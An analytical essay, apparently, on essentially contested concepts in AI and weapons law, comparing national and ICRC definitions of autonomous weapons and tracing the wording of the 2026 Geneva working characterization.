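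Waldron disagreed with the political theorist Judith Shklar, who had suggested years earlier that the phrase "the rule of law" had become an empty slogan. Arguments about rules versus discretion, and about whether judges serve the law or replace it, go back to Aristotle, so the phrase never had a clear original meaning for politicians to spoil.

Waldron also distinguished essential contestability from vagueness. People who disagree about whether Malaysia is a democracy may be arguing about a borderline case. But some people think the United States is a model democracy, while others think it is a bad example because turnout is low or poor citizens have little real power. They disagree about the core of the concept, where a vague word ought to be clear.

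Waldron revised the theory to account for the rule of law, which has no exemplar that everyone is trying to imitate. Its users share the problem of how to make laws rule instead of people, and their rival conceptions are proposed solutions. Waldron therefore called the rule of law a "solution-concept", in contrast to the "achievement-concepts" of the original theory. People may also roughly agree on what a practice involves but disagree on why it matters, and then develop it in different directions.

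### Three objections

Critics say the theory leads to relativism. If no argument can establish the best use of "democracy", a dictator's use seems as good as anyone's. Gallie replied with the case of a wavering supporter in the imaginary sport, who slightly prefers the accurate team but changes sides after seeing a superb display of fast bowling. The display also impresses the accurate team's firmer supporters, though not enough to convert them, and supporters of more distant teams take notice. All of them recognise it as evidence, so the waverer's decision can be reasonable even though no general rule required it.

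Waldron adds that some claims about a contested concept are false, for example that a private event in one person's life can be democratic. These replies give reason to reject the claim that any use is as good as any other, but they don't show that careful people will come to agree. Gallie admitted that differences of attitude with no logical justification underlie the dispute. A drafter can therefore use argument to rule out some proposals, but several may remain.

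Another objection is that the parties are talking about different things. One team tries to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, so "the champions" may just have two meanings. Gallie raised this objection and answered that the teams are playing the same game because they all learned it by imitating the same earlier players, the exemplar. That answer is little help where no exemplar exists. The objection also applies more generally. Pennanen explains in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts* that, on the classical theory, a concept consists of the necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it, so people who use different conditions have different concepts and no single concept to contest.

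Under Brun's less demanding test, two people can disagree about democracy without talking past each other if they start from the same ordinary usage and the same clear cases, such as Sweden as a democracy and North Korea as a non-democracy. Their finished theories may still contain different concepts. This seems sufficient for law, since negotiators need only know that they are trying to deal with the same cases.

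The last objection is that "essentially contested" means only "persistently contested". Waldron searched American law reviews and found the label attached to more than 40 terms, including bankruptcy, boycott and textuality, often to mean only that people disagreed fiercely and showed no sign of stopping. Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, again rejects reading "essentially" as an intensifier. Waldron takes the word to mean also that the dispute extends to clear cases as well as borderline ones, and that it improves everyone's understanding of the value at stake. Anyone who uses the label therefore has to show that the dispute improves understanding in this way.

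That reply gives "essentially" a meaning, but it doesn't prove that the concept itself causes the dispute. *What Do We Mean by Democracy?* argues that people contest democracy endlessly because of their political practices rather than because of the concept itself. Pennanen likewise points out that mutual recognition, the exemplar and the benefits of competition concern how people use a word more than what it means. If that is right, people might accept a term in a technical manual but contest it bitterly in a treaty. Changing what depends on the word might then calm a dispute that no redefinition could.

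### Scoring four terms

Autonomy is on Waldron's list from the law reviews, but those articles were not about weapons. The scores below apply the seven conditions to the terms as people use them in debates about weapons and AI models. They are matters of judgement, especially where the entry is "partly".

| Condition | Autonomy (of a weapon) | Meaningful human control | Frontier (of a model) | Systemic risk |
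|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valued achievement | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Several parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rival descriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open to change | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Used against rival uses | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Accepted exemplar | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Useful competition | No | Partly | No | Partly |

In moral philosophy, autonomy is a person's capacity for self-government, which most people admire, whereas a weapon's autonomy is only what it does without a person. An engineer and a campaigner can agree on how much autonomy a weapon has even if the engineer is proud of it and the campaigner is appalled. This autonomy has several parts, such as searching, identifying and attacking, and people disagree about which matters most. New weapons will create unforeseen cases, but these will not raise the standard for achieving autonomy,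 and no existing weapon serves as an exemplar. Separate terms for weapons that choose targets and weapons that set goals would remove much of the disagreement about the word, but not about what to ban.

"Meaningful human control" comes closest to meeting all the conditions for an essentially contested concept. "Meaningful" expresses approval. Control has several parts, including knowing what the weapon will attack, having time to stop it and answering for the result, and theories of control rank these differently. Faster weapons may change what good control requires. A soldier who sees an enemy and pulls a trigger is a possible exemplar, though hardly an authoritative one. Waldron's repair fits better, because the parties share the problem of how people can remain responsible for force when a machine picks the target. Competition between the conceptions may also have some value if it forces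 each side to explain, for instance, why a stop button is or isn't enough.

"Frontier" resembles the imaginary sport in that developers compete continuously, there is no final, and a company can usually find some test on which its own model does well. Companies use the word as praise in their announcements, but statutes use it as a label. If lawmakers replaced "frontier model" with "class A model", the duties and the complaints about them would stay the same. Rivalry between developers does improve models, but the relevant condition concerns rivalry between uses of the concept, and few people care whose use of "frontier" prevails.

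"Systemic risk" does not qualify as an essentially contested concept if the theory applies only to achievements, because the term names a danger. Some commentators consider that restriction a mistake, but Pennanen finds that the original text supports it. If the theory can also cover things people condemn, "systemic risk" fits it fairly well. Under the EU's AI Act, the term covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so one official may think first of biological weapons and another of discrimination. The term comes from finance, where one bank's failure can bring down others, but its original meaning does not settle arguments about AI.

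### An argument that drafting has limits

If some of the terms that trigger legal duties really are contested in this way, there seems to be a limit to what drafters can achieve. The argument runs as follows:

1. The terms in trigger definitions express contested values.
2. No neutral criterion ranks the rival conceptions of those values.
3. Anyone who writes a precise definition has to adopt one conception.
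4. Therefore people who hold the other conceptions will contest any precise definition.

Premise 1 is false of many definitions. Neither "trained with more than 10^26 operations" nor "0.25 to 3 horsepower" contains an evaluative word. A defender of the argument could reply that the choice of number expresses contested values, and often it does, because a drafter choosing a cut-off has to decide how much worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to burden a harmless one. But people can disagree about that ratio without having rival conceptions of anything. Waldron notes that some aims, such as the economist's goal of maximising wealth, are quite clear, and that people argue about how much weight to give them against other aims. Legislatures routinely settle disagreements about weight by voting or agreeing on a figure in between.

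Premise 2 is more plausible but too sweeping. Suppose two governments agree on scores out of 10 for three draft definitions, first for protecting civilians and then for ease of inspection. Draft A scores 8 and 3, draft B scores 3 and 8, and draft C scores 2 and 3. If a government gives protection a weight of *p* and inspection a weight of 1 − *p*, the totals are 3 + 5*p* for A, 8 − 5*p* for B and 3 − *p* for C. Draft B beats C at every weight, so both governments can discard C. Each government will prefer A if its *p* is above 0.5 and B if it is below, and the scores don't determine which weight is right.

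The premise also depends on how broadly the parties state the question. Perhaps no neutral criterion identifies the best conception of human control for all purposes. But if the governments have already agreed that an annex must give inspectors something to check, they have a criterion for that annex, and B meets it better. Brun similarly says that people can compare conceptions in general by their consistency, the evidence or the purpose they are meant to serve.

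Premise 3 doesn't account for stipulation. Legislators can give a word a technical meaning for one purpose, as they did with "frontier" in SB 53, without claiming that it is the word's true meaning. Gallie mentioned early in his paper that disputants may decide to conform to a proposed meaning because they would rather do that than go on disagreeing. According to Pennanen, the theory also allows temporary agreement for practical reasons.

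Stipulating a definition works less well when the term carries praise or blame. Suppose a treaty stipulated that a weapon was under "meaningful human control" if a commander had approved its list of targets within the past 24 hours. Any government that met this condition could announce that its weapons were under meaningful human control. Opponents would object even if they understood the treaty perfectly, because most listeners would take the phrase in its ordinary sense. Calling these weapons "category 1 systems" would remove this objection, but the treaty's supporters may prefer to keep the contested phrase because it helps them win votes.

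A drafter can also avoid choosing a conception by covering only the cases where all of them give the same result. A weapon that hunts for people for weeks and cannot be recalled would be unacceptable under almost any conception of human control. People who hold stricter conceptions will call a precise ban on such weapons under-inclusive, but they can support it as a first step.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong. Parties can contest a definition in ways that range from refusing to sign a treaty to obeying it while lobbying for an amendment, and only the more extreme ways prevent the definition from working. A party that holds a different conception has one reason to reject a definition, but it may have better reasons to accept it. The argument does succeed in a narrower class of cases, where a definition relies on an evaluative word, the parties care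 who may use that word, and they disagree about what the law is for. In those cases, no wording will satisfy all of them. "Meaningful human control" could easily meet those conditions, while a compute threshold meets at most the last.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Legislators and judges often accept the same rule without agreeing on why it is right. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that this is how law works among people who disagree about basic values. They agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without trying to settle the deeper principles. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they look for agreement on something more specific.

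Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) give many examples of people agreeing without sharing the same reasons. People who want to protect endangered species may believe in duties to nature, worry about ecosystems or hope for new medicines. People can accept a speed limit without sharing a theory of punishment. The lectures also quote Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court on why the federal Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. He said the commission couldn't do this because good arguments pointed in opposite directions, and suggested asking friends to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and then comparing the lists.

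A compute threshold is well suited to this kind of agreement. One legislator may support a threshold of 10^26 operations because they fear biological weapons, and another because they think the public should know what large companies are building. A large developer may like having a predictable line, and a small one may like being below it. None of them has to accept the others' reasons, or even think that compute is a good measure of danger.

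People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about particulars. Sunstein observes that legislators have often been able to create regulatory agencies only by telling them to do what is "feasible" or "reasonable", which leaves the hard decisions to people who didn't make the agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) considers agreements on abstract formulas crucial to making constitutions, and agreements on particular practices crucial to living under them. A treaty that required "human control" without defining it would be an abstract agreement. Every government could sign it with its own conception in mind, and the dispute would resume when one accused another of a violation.

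Because the parties to these agreements accept a rule for different reasons, they have no common basis for extending it to a case they didn't foresee, and they may split as soon as somebody proposes changing it. If cheaper computing put hundreds of models above 10^26 operations, the legislator worried about weapons might want to raise the threshold to concentrate on the most capable ones, while the advocate of public information might prefer to leave it where it was.

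Sunstein's account also relies on judges having to decide cases, and to do so quickly. A legislature under public pressure is in a somewhat similar position. But governments in the CCW can adjourn and meet again next year, so they have less reason to settle for a rule whose foundations they dispute.

### Meanings, values and interests

Not every long dispute involves an essentially contested concept. Gallie recognised that when people argue endlessly in practical life, it is often wise to suspect that their arguments cover a plain conflict of interests or tastes. Disputes over legal definitions can also arise from simple misunderstandings. These three sources of dispute call for different remedies, so it is worth trying to tell them apart.

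Suppose two governments disagree about whether a treaty on autonomous weapons should cover a drone that searches an area for six hours, picks out vehicles that match a list, and attacks unless an operator objects within 20 seconds. A mediator can begin by making both governments describe the drone without using the word "autonomous". If they then agree on what the treaty should allow the drone to do, they were using the word in different senses, and a definition or a second term will solve the problem.

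If the parties still disagree, the mediator can ask whether their positions would change if different parties stood to gain or lose. The government that wants the drone exempted could be asked whether it would say the same if only its rival owned such drones, and whether it would drop its objection if the treaty let it keep its existing stock for ten years. If it would drop the objection, that suggests interests explain much of the dispute, and exemptions, delays or compensation may resolve it. A government that keeps its position even when doing so hurts its own interests, for example by offering to give up a useful weapon, probably holds it as a matter of value. More bargaining over stocks and dates won't help much then, but the parties might still find a rule that each can accept for its own reasons.

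Governments can answer hypothetical questions dishonestly, so their conduct is better evidence. A state's definition is suspect if it excludes exactly the weapons the state owns, or if the state changed it shortly after buying them. Motives are also often mixed. The lawyers in Florida used whichever idea of the rule of law helped their client, and Waldron accepts that much of this was self-serving. But those ideas had long histories and serious defenders, and the public may have learned something from hearing them argued.

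The mediator could therefore give the same description of the drone to people with nothing to gain, such as military lawyers and ethicists from countries that neither own such weapons nor expect to face them. If nearly all of them agreed on how the treaty should treat it, the governments' interests would be the most likely cause of the deadlock. If they split along much the same lines as the governments, the dispute would probably continue even after a generous bargain.

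## Rival definitions of an autonomous weapon

By August 2020, 30 states had endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons but had no shared definition of the weapons it would cover. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects 12 definitions that states and international organisations put forward between 2012 and 2020. Some define these weapons by what they do without a person's help, and others by how sophisticated they are, whether anyone can stop them, or the harm they do.

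### Four official definitions

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Because this definition depends on what the weapon can do, the software can be very simple. European Security & Defence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) quotes UN guidance that such weapons need not use AI at all. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it can attack without the operator.

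A weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2012 version left that phrase undefined. The revision explains that a particular flotilla of ships is a specific target group but a particular model of tank is not. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this the most significant clarification in the document. The new wording settles the borderline case of the missile fired at three ships, which is semi-autonomous because the officer has selected a group. It leaves a smaller uncertainty about whether forty ships spread across 200 kilometres of sea are one "particular flotilla".

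A weapon that meets the US definition must be reviewed but is not banned. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. Lawfare describes a widespread belief, even inside the Defense Department, that the directive prohibits certain weapons. In War on the Rocks, a former Pentagon official recalls the same belief and adds that outside campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots. Both groups had apparently confused the definition with the rules for weapons that meet it.

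The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, also defines autonomous weapons by function. Its 2016 definition covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. "Select" means "search for or detect, identify, track, select", and "attack" means use force against, neutralise, damage or destroy. The definition has no semi-autonomous category and no list of exemptions.

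The UK used a much stricter definition. From 2011 its Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction", which is a test of sophistication. A British statement in Geneva in 2016 went further and required the weapon to understand what a commander intended and why. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* criticised the 2011 wording for seeming to require a degree of self-awareness. Taddeo and Blanchard objected that AI systems lacked these abilities and were very unlikely to gain them. That prediction has held up poorly, since AI agents now turn loosely worded instructions into plans and carry them out. People disagree about whether such agents "understand" what anyone intends, so a test that once clearly excluded every weapon is now hard to apply.

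China told the Geneva group in 2018 that a lethal autonomous weapon should have at least five characteristics. It is lethal, no person intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. These characteristics cover function, controllability and effect. A weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the definition, and few armed forces would want a weapon that had all five.

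In 2022 China used the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called others "acceptable" if they always remained under human control, could be suspended at any time, and complied with IHL. A weapon that nobody can suspend but that never learns fits neither category.

### Comparing all twelve

Taddeo and Blanchard gathered definitions from official documents, whether or not the state had formally endorsed them, and looked for recurring characteristics. They found four: autonomy, the capacity to adapt, human control, and the purpose for which armed forces deploy the weapon.

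Every definition involves autonomy, but several treat it as the absence of human control. Germany's covers weapons that "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions about their use. France's requires a total absence of supervision, with no link to the chain of command, and describes such weapons as not yet existing. Taddeo and Blanchard object that a weapon can operate without help while a person watches it and can stop it. If they are right, a state can't show that a weapon lacks autonomy just by showing that an operator can stop it.

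Only the French and Chinese definitions mention learning. Taddeo and Blanchard consider this a serious omission by the other ten, because learning makes a weapon less predictable. It also undermines the legal review that states must carry out on new weapons, since a weapon that keeps learning in the field changes after lawyers have examined it. But a definition that required learning would exclude simple weapons that choose their own targets by fixed rules. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the law is meant to restrict unpredictable weapons or all weapons that choose their own targets.

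The definitions also differ in the purpose they give the weapon. Those of Canada, Germany, Israel and the UK mention no purpose, and NATO's covers autonomous systems in general. China's and France's refer to lethal force. The remaining five, from the US, the ICRC, Norway, Switzerland and the Netherlands, refer in some way to targeting, but none sets out which steps of targeting the machine performs. The political scientist Heather Roff had criticised the US definition for leaving unclear whether "select" includes detecting a target.

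This comparison is good evidence that states emphasise different things, but it may overstate the number of rival definitions. Canada had no official definition, so the study used its defence department's. Norway had not settled on a legal definition. Israel's entry is mainly a warning against talking as though weapons made decisions.

Taddeo and Blanchard then propose their own definition, which they describe as value-neutral. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its internal states (roughly, the stored values that determine what it does next) to pursue a goal without another agent's direct intervention. Its users deploy it to exert physical force, and it can "identify, select or attack" a target without intervention. The US and ICRC definitions join the verbs with "and", so a weapon must both select and attack targets. Under Taddeo and Blanchard's "or",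 a homing missile could qualify because it attacks unaided, even if a pilot chose the target. Although the wording contains no praise or blame, a government that owns thousands of homing missiles would be unlikely to consider the result neutral.

### Why levels of autonomy failed

A law could instead set a threshold on a scale of autonomy, much as laws on frontier models do with training compute. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels, from a computer that gives the operator no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. Military writers often use three levels. A person "in the loop" approves each attack, a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and with a person "out of the loop" the weapon does everything itself.

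Real weapons don't fit these levels neatly. *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles in the air before attacking. People commonly program specific objectives into it before launch, which suggests a lower level. But it can then circle for up to two and a half hours, and its less determined behaviour during that time suggests a higher one.

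The Geneva experts noted in 2018 that autonomy is a spectrum, that people's understanding of it shifts as technology advances, and that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. The last point is the biggest problem for a legal threshold, because one weapon can be more autonomous than another in some functions and less in others. For example, a drone might fly itself but have an operator pick its target, while a gun bolted to a ship's deck picks its own.

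| Function | Drone | Ship's gun |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | 9 | 1 |
| Searching | 9 | 8 |
| Choosing the target | 2 | 9 |
| Attacking | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 7.25 | 6.75 |

A legal threshold of 7 would cover the drone and miss the gun, even though a person chooses the drone's targets but not the gun's. Using each weapon's highest score would rate them equally. The drafter could give most of the weight to "choosing the target", but the definition would then depend mainly on that function and hardly need the scale. The averages are also dubious because the scores are only ranks. The step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9, whereas each operation of training compute is the same size.

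A weapon's level of autonomy can also change when its crew switches modes. Scharre points out that the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships and the Army's Patriot missile defence system have modes with different degrees of autonomy. An inspector looking at one in peacetime couldn't tell which mode the crew would use in a war. The 2023 directive deals with this by requiring a review of any weapon that has an autonomous mode, subject to the exemptions.

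Some authorities doubt that there is a clear line between "automated" and "autonomous". The British Ministry of Defence wrote in 2018 that the assessment was "subjective and contextual", and the ICRC had also found no clear technical distinction. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that computer science supplies one, based on whether a system can change its internal states without another agent's direct intervention. That line may well be sharp, but rule-based and learning systems are both on the autonomous side of it, so it can't pick out the weapons that worry people most. The US and ICRC definitions don't score autonomy. They depend on whether the weapon performs two particular functions by itself.

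### Six hard cases

The practical differences are easier to see with a fixed list of weapons. The answers below depend on these facts:

- An anti-vehicle mine explodes when a vehicle passes over it.
- A ship's close-in defence gun, in automatic mode, detects and shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises.
- A pilot fires a heat-seeking missile at a chosen aircraft.
- A loitering munition circles over an area and dives on any radar of a listed type that switches on.
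- An operator picks out a tank for a drone to attack, jamming cuts the link, and the drone finishes the attack by itself.
- Software ranks possible targets, and an officer approves or rejects each one.

| Case | US (2023) | ICRC (2016) | UK (2011 to 2018) | China (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | No, excluded by name | Unclear | No | No |
| Ship's defence gun | Yes, but exempt from senior review | Yes | No | No |
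| Heat-seeking missile | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Radar-hunting munition | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drone that loses its link | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Target-nominating software | No | No | No | No |

It is unclear whether the mine meets the ICRC's definition. Its fuse reacts to a vehicle without distinguishing it from any other heavy object, but the ICRC counts detecting as a form of selecting and has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard consider a landmine merely automatic, because it responds to a trigger and pursues no goal. The mine comes closer than anything else on the list to having all the characteristics China requires, but it is excluded because it doesn't learn. It is lethal, works without anyone's intervention, usually can't be recalled and can destroy anyone's vehicle.

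The gun meets the US definition because it selects which missiles to shoot at. It needs no senior review because an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship by firing at equipment rather than people. Norway's definition would exclude the gun because it leaves out highly automatic weapons already in use that operate within tight limits of space and time. American and Norwegian officials could therefore treat the gun much alike while disagreeing about whether it is an autonomous weapon.

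Whether the US directive treats the missile as autonomous depends partly on tactics. The directive classes some missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. The same missile could count as autonomous if a pilot fired it into an area to hit whatever it found. The ICRC's wording includes the word "track", which leaves unclear whether tracking a target is enough to count as selecting it. If it is, the missile selects and attacks without intervention, but not if the pilot's earlier choice counts as the selection. The second reading seems better, since the first would make almost every homing missile an autonomous weapon, but the text permits both.

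The radar-hunting munition is more clearly an autonomous weapon than its reputation suggests. Nobody knows at launch which radar it will hit, and under the 2023 directive a type of target isn't a specific target group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* interprets the US definition as excluding only those loitering munitions that wait to attack a target a person has already designated. The Dutch definition fits the radar-hunting munition almost exactly. It covers a weapon that attacks targets matching predefined criteria after people launch it knowing that they can't stop the attack.

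The drone poses the same problem as the missile, because a person chose the tank before the link failed. Under the US directive, homing in on a selected target is a semi-autonomous function. That classification changes if the link fails before the operator chooses a target and the drone then finds a tank itself. The directive's 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to avoid selecting new targets after losing communications.

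An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous one "is intended to" attack only those an operator selected. A drone that can choose its own targets, but that its users intend to use only against targets they have chosen, seems to meet both definitions. The review rule resolves this by making the answer depend on whether the weapon has a mode in which people intend it to function autonomously. A defence department can apply this test by asking its own engineers, but a foreign inspector would have to guess. France's definition handles this case worse, because it requires a weapon to have no link to the chain of command, and the drone would meet that requirement only once it was jammed.

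The software falls outside the US definition of an autonomous weapon as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to attack. The directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among semi-autonomous functions. Switzerland's definition might cover the software, since it includes weapons systems that replace a person even partly in tasks governed by IHL, such as parts of the targeting process. But it would apply only if a program on a headquarters computer counts as a weapons system.

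The British and Chinese columns are identical, though the two definitions use different criteria. Only Britain's definition would cover a weapon that understood its commander's aims and obeyed an order to stop. A crude machine that learned new ways to kill, attacked indiscriminately and couldn't be stopped would meet only China's. Armed forces don't ordinarily use either kind of weapon.

Most of the disagreements in the table come from differences between the definitions, not from unclear wording. A Chinese lawyer who applied the American text to the ship's gun would reach the same answer as an American lawyer. The three unclear cells in the ICRC's column are a drafting problem. Adding a sentence on whether a person's earlier choice of target counts as human intervention would resolve the missile and the drone, but the mine would need a second added sentence.

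### The American definition in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a US presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Department of Defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should extend the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that directs weapons. It proposes covering any "agent", whether inside a munition or in separate software, that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated.

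The argument comes largely from the war in Ukraine, where CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. An attack by a single small drone typically requires three to six people. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types, and relies on software called Delta to integrate them. Russia is building an equivalent, and in March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, its own targeting software, a formal programme. CSIS expects such software to soon select targets and order attacks without an operator. If each drone only followed the software's instructions, a lawyer who examined the drones separately might find that none of them selected targets.

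The proposal closes that gap, but CSIS also describes its scope much more broadly, as any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. The target-nominating software in the table would fall outside the proposed definition as long as an officer approved each attack, but it would fit this description because its recommendations can lead to kills. A program that only plotted the positions of enemy vehicles on a map could also fit it.

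People apply the existing terms loosely, even to weapons already in use. CSIS calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" but also says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", by which it means a drone that can take a goal, plan a route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike. The US definition requires far less. If the V2U finds and attacks its own targets, it is an autonomous weapon under the American and ICRC definitions, even if it needs help with everything else. Automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, but the operator of a drone that has it may still choose the target.

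Critics of the American policy often worry more about what happens to weapons that meet the definition than about the definition itself. In a letter to the defense secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a rapid update might accelerate fielding, compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The 2023 revision kept the core definition, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. An analyst told Breaking Defense that this exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Scharre observes that, unlike the exemption for crewed ships and bases, it isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks.

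### Who gains from a high or low bar

A definition with a high threshold suits a government that wants to oppose autonomous weapons in public without limiting what it can develop. Britain could declare that it had no plans to acquire such weapons because its definition covered nothing it was likely to build. The campaign group Article 36, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, complained that such a statement could look progressive without constraining the development of more autonomous weapons. China's support for a ban is open to the same complaint. By 2024 the British Ministry of Defence preferred to have no official definition, partly because one might become the basis for a treaty restricting weapons that Britain wanted.

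Governments also have better reasons for setting a high bar. Navies rely on automatic guns because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. If a treaty grouped those guns with machines that hunt people, it might cast doubt on a defensive weapon that few object to. Germany argued that states can use autonomy and AI in full compliance with international law, and should therefore distinguish these technologies from lethal autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard answer that definitions of futuristic weapons divert attention from those already in use or development. That seems right when the definition limits the whole discussion, but less so when a state wants to ban only the worst cases and regulate the rest separately.

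A broad definition brings more weapons under discussion, which suits campaigners and probably also states that don't own such weapons. The ICRC's stated reason for a broad definition is that including existing weapons lets people study what makes some of them acceptable. *Box I* (2025), a statement to the Geneva group by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, similarly urged governments to keep a broad description and work out both prohibitions and duties within it. The campaign also wants to drop "lethal" from the name, since lethality is an effect of a weapon rather than a characteristic.

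A definition with a low threshold doesn't require a broad ban. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as warships and tanks, as opposed to a house that becomes a target because soldiers are using it. The ship's gun and the radar-hunting munition would be autonomous weapons under this scheme, but states could keep both. A government worried about losing its air defences therefore has less reason to fear the ICRC's definition than the table alone suggests.

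The US definition also sets a fairly low bar, but *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, lists the United States among the countries that have invested heavily in these weapons and consistently resisted a treaty. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defense secretary announced a command for such weapons on 30 September 2026.

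*Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, links states' definitions to their technological capabilities, strategic interests and ethical positions. The American case suggests that a definition's consequences matter too. A broad definition constrains the Pentagon little when it leads only to an internal review, with exemptions and a waiver for urgent needs, but the same words in a treaty could bind it to rules that other governments helped to write. China has used both broad and narrow definitions. In 2011 its army defined these weapons as ones that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The narrower list of five characteristics came in 2018, when China was addressing a group that might recommend a ban.

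## The Geneva working definition, word by word

The GGE spent nearly all of 31 August 2026, the first day of its final session, on one paragraph describing the weapons under discussion. Delegates had argued over that paragraph for almost two years. They call it a working characterization, meaning a provisional description that by itself imposes no duties, and most avoid the word "definition".

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, worked from a draft called the rolling text. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the group provisionally agreed in November 2024 to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as "an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that let it "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user intervening. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental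 Experts* (2025) lists new versions in March and May 2025, and two more on consecutive days that September. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegates were by then disputing the word "identify", which one version left out. According to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair restored the word in December, added "functionally" before "integrated" and dropped an attempt to define "lethal".

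The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has three subparagraphs. Under A, a system still meets the definition if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Under B, it still meets the definition if people can use it without killing anyone. C allows later changes to the whole description, including the exclusion of some types of system. Sari (2026) quotes the main sentence as it stood before the final session. By then the chair had added a second sentence to A, which excludes a system when the people responsible for an attack choose its specific target.

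| | November 2024 | December 2025 | June 2026 | Afternoon of 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts belong together | "integrated" | "functionally integrated" | "functionally integrated" | "operate together" |
| What the system does | identify and/or select, and engage | identify, select and engage | identify, select and engage | identify, select and engage "with lethal force" |
| Who does not intervene | a human user | a human operator | a human operating the system | a human being operating the system |

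This text became paragraph 25 in the July draft of the group's report and kept that number through the final week. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts of the debate, such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so they are more reliable for what delegates wanted than for their exact words.

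### Parts that operate together

An autonomous weapon's sensors, targeting software and launcher may be kilometres apart, and the phrase "functionally integrated" was meant to cover such a system as a whole. Russia wanted the definition to do this and offered to work with any wording that achieved it. The United States said the phrase didn't work, because what mattered was whether the components' functions were integrated. Weapons often rely on a great deal of outside information, and Israel feared that the phrase would make the sources of that information part of the weapon. India added that many of the components have more civilian uses than military ones.

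That afternoon the chair replaced the phrase with "operate together". According to the United Nations transcript, Russia, Britain, France and Brazil all accepted the new wording that day. Pakistan accepted it on the understanding that it covers components in separate units. The United Arab Emirates thought the old phrase was more precise, and Bangladesh feared that the new one would create uncertainty about networked systems, but by evening the chair considered the point nearly settled.

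The change probably did not affect which weapons the definition covers. Drones and command software like those CSIS describes in Ukraine would form one system under either wording, provided the software chose the targets and the drones attacked them without anyone intervening. Australia understood the text not to cover software that merely supplies information to an autonomous weapon. Some cases will be borderline, such as a satellite that updates a munition's battlefield data every second, but these are ordinary ambiguities that a drafter can settle with another sentence.

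### All three functions at once

A machine or a person can perform each of the three functions, which gives eight combinations. The November 2024 wording covers three of them, in which the machine engages the target and also identifies it, selects it or both. "Select and engage" would cover two, and "identify, select and engage" would cover one, in which the machine performs all three functions. Requiring the machine to perform an additional function can only narrow a definition or leave its scope unchanged.

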